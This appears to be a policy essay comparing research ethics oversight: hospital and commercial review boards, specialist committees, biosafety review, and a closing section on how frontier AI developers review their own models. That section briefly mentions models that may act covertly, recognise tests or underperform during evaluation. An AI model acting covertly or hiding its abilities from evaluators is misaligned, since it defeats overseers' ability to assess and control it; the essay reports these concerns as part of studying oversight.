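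This evidence weakens the claim that local knowledge regularly improves decisions, but it doesn't show that local knowledge is worthless. Suppose one hospital in fifty has an investigator who should not run a trial. Local boards that caught every such case would still make only minor changes at the other 49 hospitals, so a count of changes would make the boards look almost useless. The Veterans Affairs study was also a low-risk survey, which gave boards little reason to worry about equipment or emergency care.

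Dove's own evidence comes from observing five British research ethics committees for a year in 2016. The committees followed the same agenda and discussed applications in much the same way, and even those far apart held similar values. But committees that follow the same procedure can still reach different decisions, as they did in England when given identical applications as an exercise. Dove's observations are therefore stronger evidence that location has little effect on how committees work than that committees reach the same decisions.

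Distance can even help, because some of the single-board staff whom Klitzman and colleagues interviewed found it easier to be objective about researchers they had never met. A local board may know that a researcher cuts corners but find it harder to act on that knowledge if the researcher is also a vice-dean.

### Ways to keep local knowledge

Letting a hospital opt out is the simplest safeguard, and the Common Rule already allows it. It works well if a state's law forbids part of a study or the hospital lacks essential equipment. But it is a crude way to deal with an excessive payment or a badly translated form, because the hospital's patients lose access to the trial over something the board could fix. If the hospital doesn't explain why it opted out, the other sites also don't learn about the problem.

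Several local chairs told Klitzman that they liked the cancer institute's early system of facilitated review, which let them amend the central board's decisions. But such amendments bring back many of the differences that a single board was meant to remove. The institute now requires hospitals in its trials to use the central board as their board of record.

A board could also include local people. At the HHS workshop, Klitzman suggested that perhaps 5% or 10% of members should come from the communities where research takes place. The cancer institute's board has 15 to 20 members and serves 2,700 institutions, so 10% would mean at most two people. They might notice a confusing consent form, but they could not know the local conditions at all 2,700 institutions. Thomas proposed a separate community panel for each area, which could advise on many studies there but would need funding.

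Bringing a local consultant into the discussion only when a site raises a difficult question would be more practical than adding a board member for every hospital, and everybody could see who supplied the information. But a consultant who works for the hospital may hesitate to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders.

A site check covers whether a particular hospital can run a study safely, separately from whether the study is ethical. Hospitals already check their own staff and equipment under single review. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, they should also tell the single board about local laws, usual treatments and patients that may affect the study. Britain once gave local committees a similar job for studies at several sites. They had a fixed time to consider the site, the researcher and the facilities, but could not reopen the ethical decision.

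Of these remedies, the site check makes the best use of people on site, but it risks becoming another layer of paperwork. Sarah Edwards told the HHS workshop about a 2011 British paper that called it "absurdly duplicative" to require both a site assessment and separate approval from hospital managers. One check should be enough if a named person is in charge of it and can call the board and get a reply. A short form may be enough for a simple study of a common disease, but a trial in which usual care varies or an investigator has a troubled record needs a conversation and perhaps a visit.

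### What nobody has measured

In 2019 Klitzman and colleagues found no published research that directly examined how well central boards reviewed studies, including how they handled local issues. A year later Holly Taylor, an NIH bioethicist, told the HHS workshop that there was still no validated way to measure how well any kind of board reviews studies.

People who use single boards still disagree about which local information to ask for. When CTTI interviewed 34 people about single review, choosing and using this information was a persistent concern, according to *Single IRB Concerns Include IT Limitations, Process Variations* (2022). A SMART IRB working group then drafted recommendations for making the process more uniform, as The Elm announced in *SMART IRB Consent Harmonization Recommendations Open for Public Comment* (2023). A uniform form would save hospitals time, but it could omit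 an important question, which would then go unasked at every hospital.

Single boards could start by recording which local facts they ask for and which ones change a decision, as Klitzman's team recommends. These records would still miss facts that nobody told the boards. To find those omissions, researchers could ask staff at a sample of approved sites to read the information the board had. If the staff added something important, the researchers could tell the board and see whether it changed its decision. They could also record whether the hospital's own board had known it.

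## Specialist expertise and where it can be gathered

A board that knows its hospital well may still not understand the experiment it has to judge. Most members are volunteers who review whatever their colleagues propose, so they may see an unusual type of study only once in several years. In the late 1990s the HHS inspector general complained that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Saginur, Dent and colleagues (2008) quote this complaint in *Ontario Cancer Research Ethics Board*, their account of setting up a specialist board.

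A specialist field can have few trials to review. Gene therapy treats disease by changing a patient's genes, and in 2007 one specialist committee reviewed 17 trials of it for the whole of Britain, according to the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee's *Fourteenth annual report*. If those trials had been shared equally among 67 committees, the number England has now, each would have seen about one every four years. A committee can invite an expert to advise it, but it first has to realise that it needs one, and it has no earlier cases of its own to compare with the new trial.

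### Specialist boards in Ontario and Britain

The Ontario Cancer Research Ethics Board began reviewing studies in January 2004. Its members included cancer doctors, nurses with experience of cancer research, specialists in ethics, law, pharmacy and statistics, and community members or cancer survivors. The board encouraged each hospital to choose a representative to sit on it. Hospitals could decide study by study whether to use this board or their own.

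| Year | New studies | Hospitals using it as their board | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 19 | 5 | 29 days |
| 2005 | 31 | 7 | just over 3 months |
| 2006 | 56 | 14 | 70 working days |

Approval slowed as the board grew. It took 70 working days in 2006, and for 38 of those the board was waiting for researchers to reply. Approved studies also kept adding work through amendments, renewals and injury reports, and nearly 90% of the trials submitted since 2004 were still active at the end of 2006.

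Non-academic hospitals with little expertise in reviewing cancer research joined the central board first, and large academic hospitals joined last. Saginur and colleagues suggest that the large hospitals were more satisfied with their own boards. Of the 54 clinical trials submitted to the central board in 2006, 47 ran at only one or two Ontario hospitals, so it cannot have prevented much duplicate review. Its expertise was probably the main attraction for small hospitals.

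The paper reports how many studies the board received and how long they took, but it does not show that the board made better decisions. Five of its six authors had worked for the board or advised it. They write that a specialised central board "intuitively makes sense", and their case for better decisions rests on that intuition. Still, 14 of the 27 Ontario hospitals that ran cancer trials voluntarily began using the board within three years.

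In 1993 Britain created a single committee for the whole field of gene therapy. The Gene Therapy Advisory Committee had fifteen medical, scientific and lay members, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity. One group of new members consisted of a geneticist, a pathologist, a specialist in infectious diseases, a clergyman and a retired surgeon. Clinica's *GTAC (Gene Therapy Advisory Committee) reports state of UK gene therapy R&D* records that British researchers had run 72 gene therapy trials with more than 400 patients by the end of 2000. With so few trials in the country, a committee that has seen most of them has a good basis for judging the next.

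The committee's overview was most useful when something went wrong abroad, because it could apply the lesson to all the British trials at once. Children in a French trial developed leukaemia after gene therapy for X-SCID, an inherited disorder that leaves a child almost without an immune system. Doctors in London had treated five children with a similar technique, and none showed signs of leukaemia. In March 2003 the committee met the government's drug safety advisers to consider every trial that used retroviruses, the kind of virus that carried the new gene. The two groups recommended more research and longer monitoring of patients, the Progress Educational Trust reports. The committee decided that withdrawing approval from the London trial would be unethical, but its chair wanted doctors to decide on each new patient individually.

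The government nevertheless closed the committee in late 2012, after a review of public advisory bodies. *Moving Forward on Shifting Sands*, an article on the regulation of gene therapy, says that three "largely nonspecialized" ethics committees took over its work. At least two members moved to one of these, in west London, according to Research Professional News (2012). The committee had considered only seven new protocols in 2010, according to the *Gene Therapy Advisory Committee (GTAC) annual report 2010* (2012). At that rate, its three successors would have averaged two or three a year each.

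Britain, however, kept scientific review centralised. Under the arrangement described in the Health Research Authority's *Gene Therapy Advisory Committee*, the medicines regulator assesses every application and, where appropriate, sends it to a group of outside experts. The ethics committee can then rely on their view of safety and concentrate on questions such as consent.

Greater expertise can outweigh the danger of depending on one board. Suppose a cancer trial at twenty hospitals has a serious flaw, and each hospital's general board has a 30% chance of missing it. On average, six hospitals will run the flawed trial. If one specialist board reviews the trial for all twenty and has only a 10% chance of missing the flaw, the average falls to two, but if that board misses it, all twenty hospitals will run the trial.

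### Expertise on animal committees

American animal care and use committees must include a veterinarian, but no member has to know the field of research under review or the methods that could replace animals. Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals*, though they accept that no committee could have expertise in so many technical areas. Many scientific journals avoid this problem by sending each paper to people who study the condition it addresses.

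Most US research institutions also let a single committee member approve a proposal, so the decision may depend on what one person knows. US scientists must consider alternatives to procedures that cause more than slight or momentary pain, but they don't have to use them. They must also assure the committee that they are not repeating earlier work, but the committee doesn't have to check. In the European Union, scientists must use an alternative if one exists and must weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit.

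The paper comes from the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a research and advocacy organisation that promotes non-animal methods (Nutrition Insight, *End of an era?*). It summarises earlier literature and did not test whether committees with more experts decide differently. But outside research supports part of the criticism. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve studies from several countries and found weaknesses in how committees considered replacing animals, using fewer of them or reducing their suffering, and in how they weighed harms and benefits.

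A shared panel could advise many institutions on whether laboratory-grown tissue could replace a mouse, because experts can judge this without visiting the animals, but the veterinarian who checks whether the animals are in pain has to be on site.

### Containment and the danger of the organism

A biosafety review has to assess both the laboratory's containment and the risks of the organism. Judging containment requires knowing whether the air filters work, whether staff have practised for a spill and who will notice if a freezer is left unlocked. An IBC can visit the laboratory to find out. But knowing the laboratory does not help it predict whether a virus with a new surface protein will spread more easily or escape people's immunity. Few scientists can judge that, and most institutions employ none of them.

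There is very little evidence on how much IBCs vary. Nobody appears to have published a test in which several of them review the same experiment, as Plous and Herzog did with animal committees. The nearest research surveys biosafety staff. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports on a 2024 survey sent to 1,096 biosafety professionals and committee contacts, of whom 541 answered at least part. It covered their knowledge of the rules on risky research and how effective they thought various measures were. Such answers may reveal gaps in training, but they can't show whether two committees would require the same kind of laboratory for the same virus.

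Meeting minutes may soon provide better evidence. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that institutions must post the minutes of all IBC meetings held since June 1, 2025, and NIH's draft rules would require every institution to use the same template. Outsiders could then compare how thoroughly committees discuss similar work. They would still need to have several committees review the same experiment to find out how much of the difference comes from the committees themselves.

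An IBC must currently get NIH's approval before letting a laboratory work at a lower containment level. Under the draft, IBCs would make that decision themselves for organisms that rarely cause serious disease. For more dangerous organisms, NIH would decide the first time, and IBCs could approve the lower level after that. This division seems sensible because the first decision requires expertise on the organism, while later ones mostly require knowledge of the laboratory.

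### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In 2022 researchers at Boston University reported that they had given the original coronavirus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The virus uses this protein to enter cells, and the researchers wanted to know whether it was the reason Omicron usually caused milder illness. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, compared with none for Omicron and all for the original strain, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022).

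When newspapers reported the result, Boston University pointed out that its IBC, which includes local residents, and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research. The commission told CBS News that it had approved a protocol the scientists submitted in March 2020. That protocol cannot have mentioned Omicron, which did not appear until November 2021, although someone may have amended it later.

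The NIH institute that funds infectious disease research had supported the team but learned of the experiment from the news. One of its directors, Emily Erbelding, said the grant applications had not specified this work, according to a STAT report that Slashdot quotes. The team's leader replied that the institute's money had not paid for this part of the research, so the team had no duty to declare it. He also admitted that the guidelines were not completely clear, as Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

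At the time, research funded by HHS needed extra review if scientists could reasonably anticipate that it would make a potential pandemic pathogen more virulent or transmissible. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* found it unclear whether the experiment had broken this rule. The answer depends largely on which strain the hybrid is compared with. The university said the research had made the virus less dangerous, which was true in mice relative to the original strain. But the hybrid was deadlier to mice than Omicron, the variant infecting people in 2022. One critic worried that the hybrid combined Omicron's ability to evade antibodies with a greater ability to cause disease.

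The local reviewers were in a good position to judge the laboratory, and STAT found no evidence that anyone had worked there improperly or unsafely. According to Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request*, NIH's questions about how the paper had credited its grants had nothing to do with safety. A virologist who had seen many such proposals could have helped with the separate question of whether anyone should make the hybrid at all. Federal experts had no chance to advise on it, because nobody sent them the experiment.

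### Who reviews dangerous pathogen research now

The current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026. The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven ways include making it spread more easily, helping it defeat a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that might do one of these things can get federal money only after a central review to make sure it will not.

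| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Decides whether the proposal might fall under the policy, and signs a statement saying so |
| Local review entity | Analyses the risks with the scientist, writes a plan to reduce them and checks every year that the scientist is following it |
| Federal review body | Examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days |
| Funding agency | Checks the scientists' statements and makes the final decision |
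| IBC | Continues to review containment under NIH's separate rules |

The local entity must have at least five members who know enough life science to review this kind of work. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents and IBC members. The federal body will draw on a much wider range of people, including microbiologists, doctors, ethicists and experts in biosafety, cybersecurity and law enforcement. This arrangement matches where the knowledge is quite well, except at the first step, when a scientist has to recognise the danger before any federal expert sees the proposal. The test is whether people with relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", so an institution without such people may get this wrong in good faith.

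As a check, the policy lets the federal body audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered. Even at that maximum, a random audit would miss three in four mistaken statements. The funding agency is supposed to look at all the statements on proposals it may fund, so it might catch some of the rest.

Under these rules, the Boston team could not have avoided the local assessment by funding the experiment from another source, because an institution that receives federal life science funds must now assess all its life science research, whoever pays for it. But the federal body reviews only projects that an agency is considering for funding. The university would have to report a privately funded experiment of this kind to its main federal funder once a year, possibly after the experiment was over. The definitions also don't settle whether to compare a hybrid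 with the older strain or the newer one.

The system is not yet complete. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the federal body and 120 days to publish guidance. Those deadlines fell in October and November 2026, and NIH does not appear to have announced that either is ready. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their local entities. Research that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous remains paused.

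### A national agency and its critics

Many biosecurity specialists want a permanent agency instead of a review body attached to the funders. According to a Congressional Research Service report that Legis1 (2026) summarises, no single federal law enforces biosafety outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. A private laboratory that takes no federal money and works with nothing on the list may therefore face little federal review.

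*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, proposes an agency separate from every department that funds, conducts or promotes life science research, and compares it with the regulators of air travel and nuclear power. The federal review body would not meet this standard, because the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision. NTI (2025), a security non-profit, also wants an independent agency, but one that would help researchers build safety into their work as well as police them.

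Congress has taken only early steps. The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, and a Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another bill on biosecurity oversight in February 2026. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome that bill in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*. The Federation of American Scientists calls one section of the bill the first legislative step towards a single dedicated body.

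Critics fear that central reviewers will lose touch with laboratories. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) calls recent federal efforts "top-down, rigid, and reactive" and criticizes their focus on the research proposal. Experiments change after they are funded, and local people are the first to know. The July policy partly addresses this by requiring the local entity to check projects every year and scientists to stop and report if the danger grows. But the federal body will still depend on local people for this information, so it will know no more than they do.

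Rules written far from the laboratory can also stop the wrong work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, as saying that the new policy could be too lax or too strict. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from HHS's preparedness office (ASPR), says the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with a single clear standard. Lipsitch's doubt suggests that the standard is still open to interpretation, so the choice of experts will matter a great deal.

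In a small field, those experts may all know one another. The people best able to judge a gene therapy trial are often those who run such trials, and they may share the same blind spots or hesitate to refuse a colleague. Britain's gene therapy committee gave a favourable opinion to all seven new protocols it considered in 2010. The protocols may have been good, since the committee also advised researchers before they applied, but the committee may also have been lenient. It published its members' interests and used outside advisers, which would have helped with both problems. The US policy requires the federal body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It does not limit how long they may serve or reserve places for people who currently run laboratories.

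## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Even expert reviewers may approve a bad study if they could lose something by refusing it. A hospital's board may lose the hospital a grant, a commercial board may lose a customer, and a government reviewer may anger the minister who sets its budget. Applicants who can choose their reviewer can also look for a lenient one.

### What a refusal costs the reviewer

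Members of a local board work alongside the people whose research they judge, and grants for that research help support their employer. Reviewers inside AI companies are in much the same position. Most local board members also review in their spare time. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* warned in 1996 that pressures on time and resources were weakening local review, and found that some boards spent only a minute or two on each study.

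Federal rules bar members from reviewing studies in which they have a personal conflict of interest, but in a 2015 survey of academic boards led by Eric Campbell, 25% of the members who reported conflicts had voted on such a study. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, cites this figure in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The rules do not require boards to manage the institution's own financial interest, but four of the five hospital, university and other affiliated boards that GAO studied in detail kept the people who raise research money off the board.

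A commercial board depends on fees from the companies and researchers it reviews. Even if the fee is the same for a refusal as for an approval, a disappointed customer can take the next study elsewhere. The company that owns the board may also sell the customer advice on designing trials, and its investors may own shares in the drug company. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample barred business staff from serving as members, which stops salespeople from voting, but the members still know that their company needs customers.

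A government reviewer doesn't need customers, and applicants usually can't go to a competitor. But the department it belongs to may want the research to go ahead, or may be paying for it. OHRP, for example, is part of HHS and checks research that HHS supports. In 2013 it found that consent forms for a trial of oxygen levels in premature babies had left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in one group. It then suspended its enforcement action until it had written guidance on which risks researchers must disclose. Nearly ten years later, GAO found the guidance still unfinished. GAO does not suggest that anyone pressured OHRP. In 2017 the HHS inspector general found that the office generally acted independently, but recommended stronger protection for its independence.

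Ministers can also weaken a reviewer without interfering in its decisions, by cutting its staff or closing it, as Britain did with its gene therapy committee. Political pressure can make a reviewer too strict, because newspapers will ask who approved a trial that injures somebody but seldom investigate a useful trial that never began.

### The 2009 undercover test

In 2008 GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a device called Adhesiabloc, a fluid that surgeons would pour into a woman's abdomen after an operation. They wrote a vague protocol for testing it and sent it to three commercial boards, which they picked because their initial paperwork looked less demanding than other boards' (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

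Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, asked for a few small changes, including a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. It then approved the study by seven votes to none and called the device "probably very safe" in its minutes. The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Coast could have checked this in the FDA's online database, but it didn't. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, which did not exist.

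The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted to see the animal results. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the lead researcher's fake CV or forged medical licence.

*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing, suggests why Coast was so careless. Coast's members normally voted within 48 hours of receiving a protocol, and its chair had voted for this one without reading all of it. Coast had also sent out a coupon for a free first review, worth $1,300. In it, Coast invited researchers to try Coast and another board at the same time, and promised to destroy their papers if they preferred the other board.

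Representative Edward Markey said Coast's records showed that it had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed in five years. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count and said that later audits had reversed some approvals. A perfect approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review than it sounds, because even careful boards seldom refuse a protocol outright.

GAO also invented a review board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. According to the subcommittee's chair, Bart Stupak, the company's research coordinator had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround. HHS had registered the board without checking that it was real. Three employees handled about 600 applications a month, which included all registrations and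 related promises to follow federal rules.

The test does not show how many commercial boards would have approved the study, because GAO tried only three and chose them for their light paperwork. It also does not show that hospital boards are better, because GAO didn't send them the protocol. GAO did not establish that the fluid would have been dangerous. Dueber testified that an outside expert thought it safe, while the manager of one of the other boards feared serious infections. But Coast had approved the study without evidence about the fluid's safety, so its review was poor even if the fluid was safe.

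An FDA official told the hearing that a real study of such a device would also have needed the FDA's approval. That requirement should have protected patients if the company was honest, but a company willing to forge its clearance might not have sought the approval.

In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new patients into existing ones. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) states that Coast was then overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators. The FDA had no specific evidence that any of these studies lacked proper protection, but the board's failure raised doubts about all of them. Several large customers left and the company closed, according to FDA Law Blog's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. A bad reputation can ruin a commercial board, but Coast's customers left only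 after the government exposed its failure.

### Who owns the commercial boards

The commercial boards have since grown and merged. In the FDA data that GAO analysed, independent boards, most of which are commercial, reviewed 25% of the research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. By then they reviewed more than university boards did, although the pandemic may have reduced the universities' share. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the independent boards' portion, or roughly 44% of the total. WCG was formed in a merger that included Copernicus, the board that oversaw the fraudulent Ketek site.

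Speed is one reason for this growth. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two affiliated boards took about 18 weeks. Better staffing may explain some of the gap, since many commercial boards pay their members and meet several times a week, while hospital boards rely on volunteers. Hospital boards may also try to improve a study's design.

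Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed worried that private equity owners would put profit or speed ahead of patients. One thought the boards had well-trained staff and deserved trust. There was no validated measure to test these opinions against.

FDA inspections provide slightly stronger evidence. From 2010 to 2021, 7% of inspections of independent boards found violations serious enough for official action, compared with 4% of inspections of all boards. But the FDA doesn't choose which boards to inspect at random, and the violations it cited most often in its letters concerned missing minutes and written procedures, so these rates may not reflect the quality of the boards' decisions.

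### How choice helps a bad protocol

Suppose a board wrongly approves a bad protocol 10% of the time. A sponsor that must accept the first board's answer has a 10% chance of success. If it can try five boards, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one approves is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The sponsor now succeeds about 41% of the time, although no board has become more careless. With ten boards, the chance is about 65%. Being able to choose the board is especially valuable to the sponsor when a single board reviews the whole study, because one approval covers every site, whereas a lenient board at one hospital can approve the study only there.

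The calculation overstates the danger if boards tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose half of each board's mistakes concern flaws that every board would miss. Those protocols pass at the first attempt, so trying more boards makes no difference. For the remaining protocols, each board's error rate is about 5%. The overall chance of getting a bad protocol past at least one of five boards is then about 28%. If all the boards made the same mistakes, that chance would stay at 10%.

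Knowing about an earlier refusal should also make boards more careful. If the first board has a 10% error rate and the next four have a 5% rate because they know of the earlier refusals, the sponsor gets an approval about 27% of the time. The sponsor may also fix the protocol between attempts, so a later approval may be correct.

But the calculation also assumes that the sponsor doesn't know which boards are lenient. Suppose nine boards out of ten approve 5% of bad protocols and the tenth approves 55%. The average is still 10%, but a sponsor that knows which board is lenient has a 55% chance of getting a bad protocol approved on the first attempt. GAO's investigators looked for lenient boards by comparing paperwork, and one of the three they found approved their protocol.

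Nobody knows how often real sponsors do this. In 1998 the HHS inspector general reported hearing of "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers unhappy with one board had switched to another without telling the new board about the first. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors and researchers to disclose earlier reviews. Most of the 55 comments it received came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice and did not think it was a significant problem. The FDA (2006) concluded that the practice either didn't happen or was too small a problem to need a new rule. The comments were weak evidence, because a board that isn't told about an earlier refusal is unlikely to find out about it.

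### How one mistake spreads

How a study is divided among boards affects how mistakes spread, even if nobody shops around. Suppose an unacceptable study has 40 sites and each board has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. As in the earlier example of twenty hospitals, the average number of sites wrongly approved is the same with separate boards as with one, but the worst case is very different.

| | 40 separate boards | One board |
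|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites wrongly approved | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no site is wrongly approved | 13% | 95% |
| Chance that more than five are | 1.4% | 5% |
| Chance that all 40 are | Practically zero | 5% |

Which arrangement is safer depends on the kind of harm. If each bad site injures about the same number of patients, the average harm is the same under both. If 40 bad sites together would do far more than 20 times the harm of two, perhaps by destroying public trust in trials, separate boards are safer. A single board is safer when one wrong approval is enough to cause the harm. If the study involved a virus that could escape and cause an epidemic, separate boards would give it an 87% chance of being approved somewhere, compared with 5% for a single board.

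Separate boards protect less against the worst case when they miss the same flaws. If half the mistakes concern flaws that every board misses, all 40 boards will be wrong in one such study out of 40. The forged licence in GAO's test was a flaw of this kind, since three boards saw it and none objected.

A single board with more expertise may make fewer mistakes, as in the cancer trial example, but it may also review hundreds of other studies, as Coast did. WCG and Advarra each run several boards, so one board's bad decision may not affect the others, but a bad company-wide policy could affect them all.

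### Safeguards

The most direct remedy for shopping would be to have someone other than the sponsor assign the board. In the example above, this would cut the chance of getting a bad protocol approved from 41% to 10%, provided the sponsor couldn't ask for another board after a refusal. The sponsor could still pay for the review, but a board would gain no extra business by being lenient. NIH can already name the single board for a study it funds. A wider system would need to match unusual studies to boards with the right expertise and protect whoever made the assignments from lobbying by sponsors and boards.

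Making sponsors disclose earlier refusals is less disruptive, but the details are difficult. In its 2002 proposal, the FDA asked whether a demand for major changes should count as an unfavourable decision. It should, and so should a withdrawn application. GAO's investigators withdrew their application from the two boards that criticised it, before either had reviewed it further, and a real sponsor could do the same to avoid a refusal it would have to disclose. The FDA also worried that a second board might copy a well-known institution's decision, even a bad one. Passing on the first board's reasons would reduce this risk, because the second board could check them.

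*Under scrutiny* reports that hospital staff who supported the disclosure rule argued that boards were working without knowing what other boards had decided. Opponents wanted proof of a problem first. Disclosure would not stop a sponsor from going straight to the most lenient board, because the sponsor would have no refusal to disclose.

Inspections could catch such a board, but they are rare. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed about 133 a year and OHRP about seven. According to *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a brief from the foundation Arnold Ventures, both agencies rely largely on boards to report their own violations. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations.

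The agencies also lack reliable figures on how much each board reviews, which they need to choose where to inspect. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each board, making each look eight times as busy as the organisation's average board.

The FDA and OHRP had made some progress on GAO's recommendations by December 2025, according to GAO's online record. The FDA had found that independent boards reviewed about half the research it regulates but received less than 5% of its inspections, and it planned to visit each one at least once every five years. OHRP was still working on a better way to choose which boards to inspect, and said staff cuts had slowed this work.

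Inspectors would learn more if they also sent boards test protocols with known flaws, as GAO did. GAO's 2023 report listed this among several ways to measure how well boards protect people. HHS met with experts about the options but adopted no new ones.

If boards published their decisions, outsiders could look for unusually lenient boards without waiting for an inspector. Markey learned of Coast's approval record only because a congressional committee had demanded it. Boards would need to publish the changes they asked for and their reasons, because approval rates alone wouldn't distinguish a careful board that improves every protocol before approving it from one that approves every protocol unread. They could leave out trade secrets and patients' details.

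A right of appeal would protect researchers from a mistaken or hostile board. But if only applicants can appeal, and the second board starts afresh, a bad protocol gets another chance. If each board wrongly approves 10% of bad protocols, the overall chance of approval for a bad protocol would rise from 10% to 19%. The appeal board should therefore see the first board's reasons and have to answer them. Patients and hospital staff should also be able to challenge an approval, because a sponsor has no reason to appeal against a decision in its favour.

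## AI review inside each developer

Frontier developers choose and pay their own reviewers and write most of the rules those reviewers apply. It is as if a drug company ran its own review board and had also drafted the Common Rule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such rules in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the rules of twelve companies. The first feature it lists is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds new safeguards. The comparison predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules. It also covers what companies have promised, which may not match how carefully they review a model.

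### From first test to release

Suppose a company has trained a model that is much better at biology than its last one. Staff first test it for dangerous abilities. They may ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or compare plans written by people with and without its help. They also try to get the model to perform as well as it can, because otherwise a dangerous model can look harmless.

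Staff then compare the results with the company's thresholds. If the model has reached a threshold, or staff can't rule that out, they assess the safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of users, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts write a risk report that estimates the danger left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it relies heavily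 on the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders, who decide. The board can reverse their decision. A further document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws, describes the 2025 framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

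Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must then approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before the company releases the model widely.

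| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written case | Risk report | Capabilities report and safeguards report | Safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Internal governance body |
| What the public sees | A report on each major release, and a risk report every three to six months | A report on each major release | A report on each major release |

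OpenAI's safety group only advises, so it can't veto a project as an IRB can. At Anthropic, both people who make the decision work for the company, including the officer whose approval the policy requires. The Common Rule requires each IRB to include an outsider, but none of the three companies' policies requires one among the people who make the first decision.

The published reports are long and sometimes frank. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The company can cut material from the public version to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must disclose each cut. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people could notice a misleading cut.

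### Three thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but they define the threshold differently.

Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

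OpenAI's "High" level also concerns people with basic training, but it covers help in creating known biological or chemical threats and compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The threshold in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework concerned people with low to medium resources and depended on how much extra harm the model was expected to cause.

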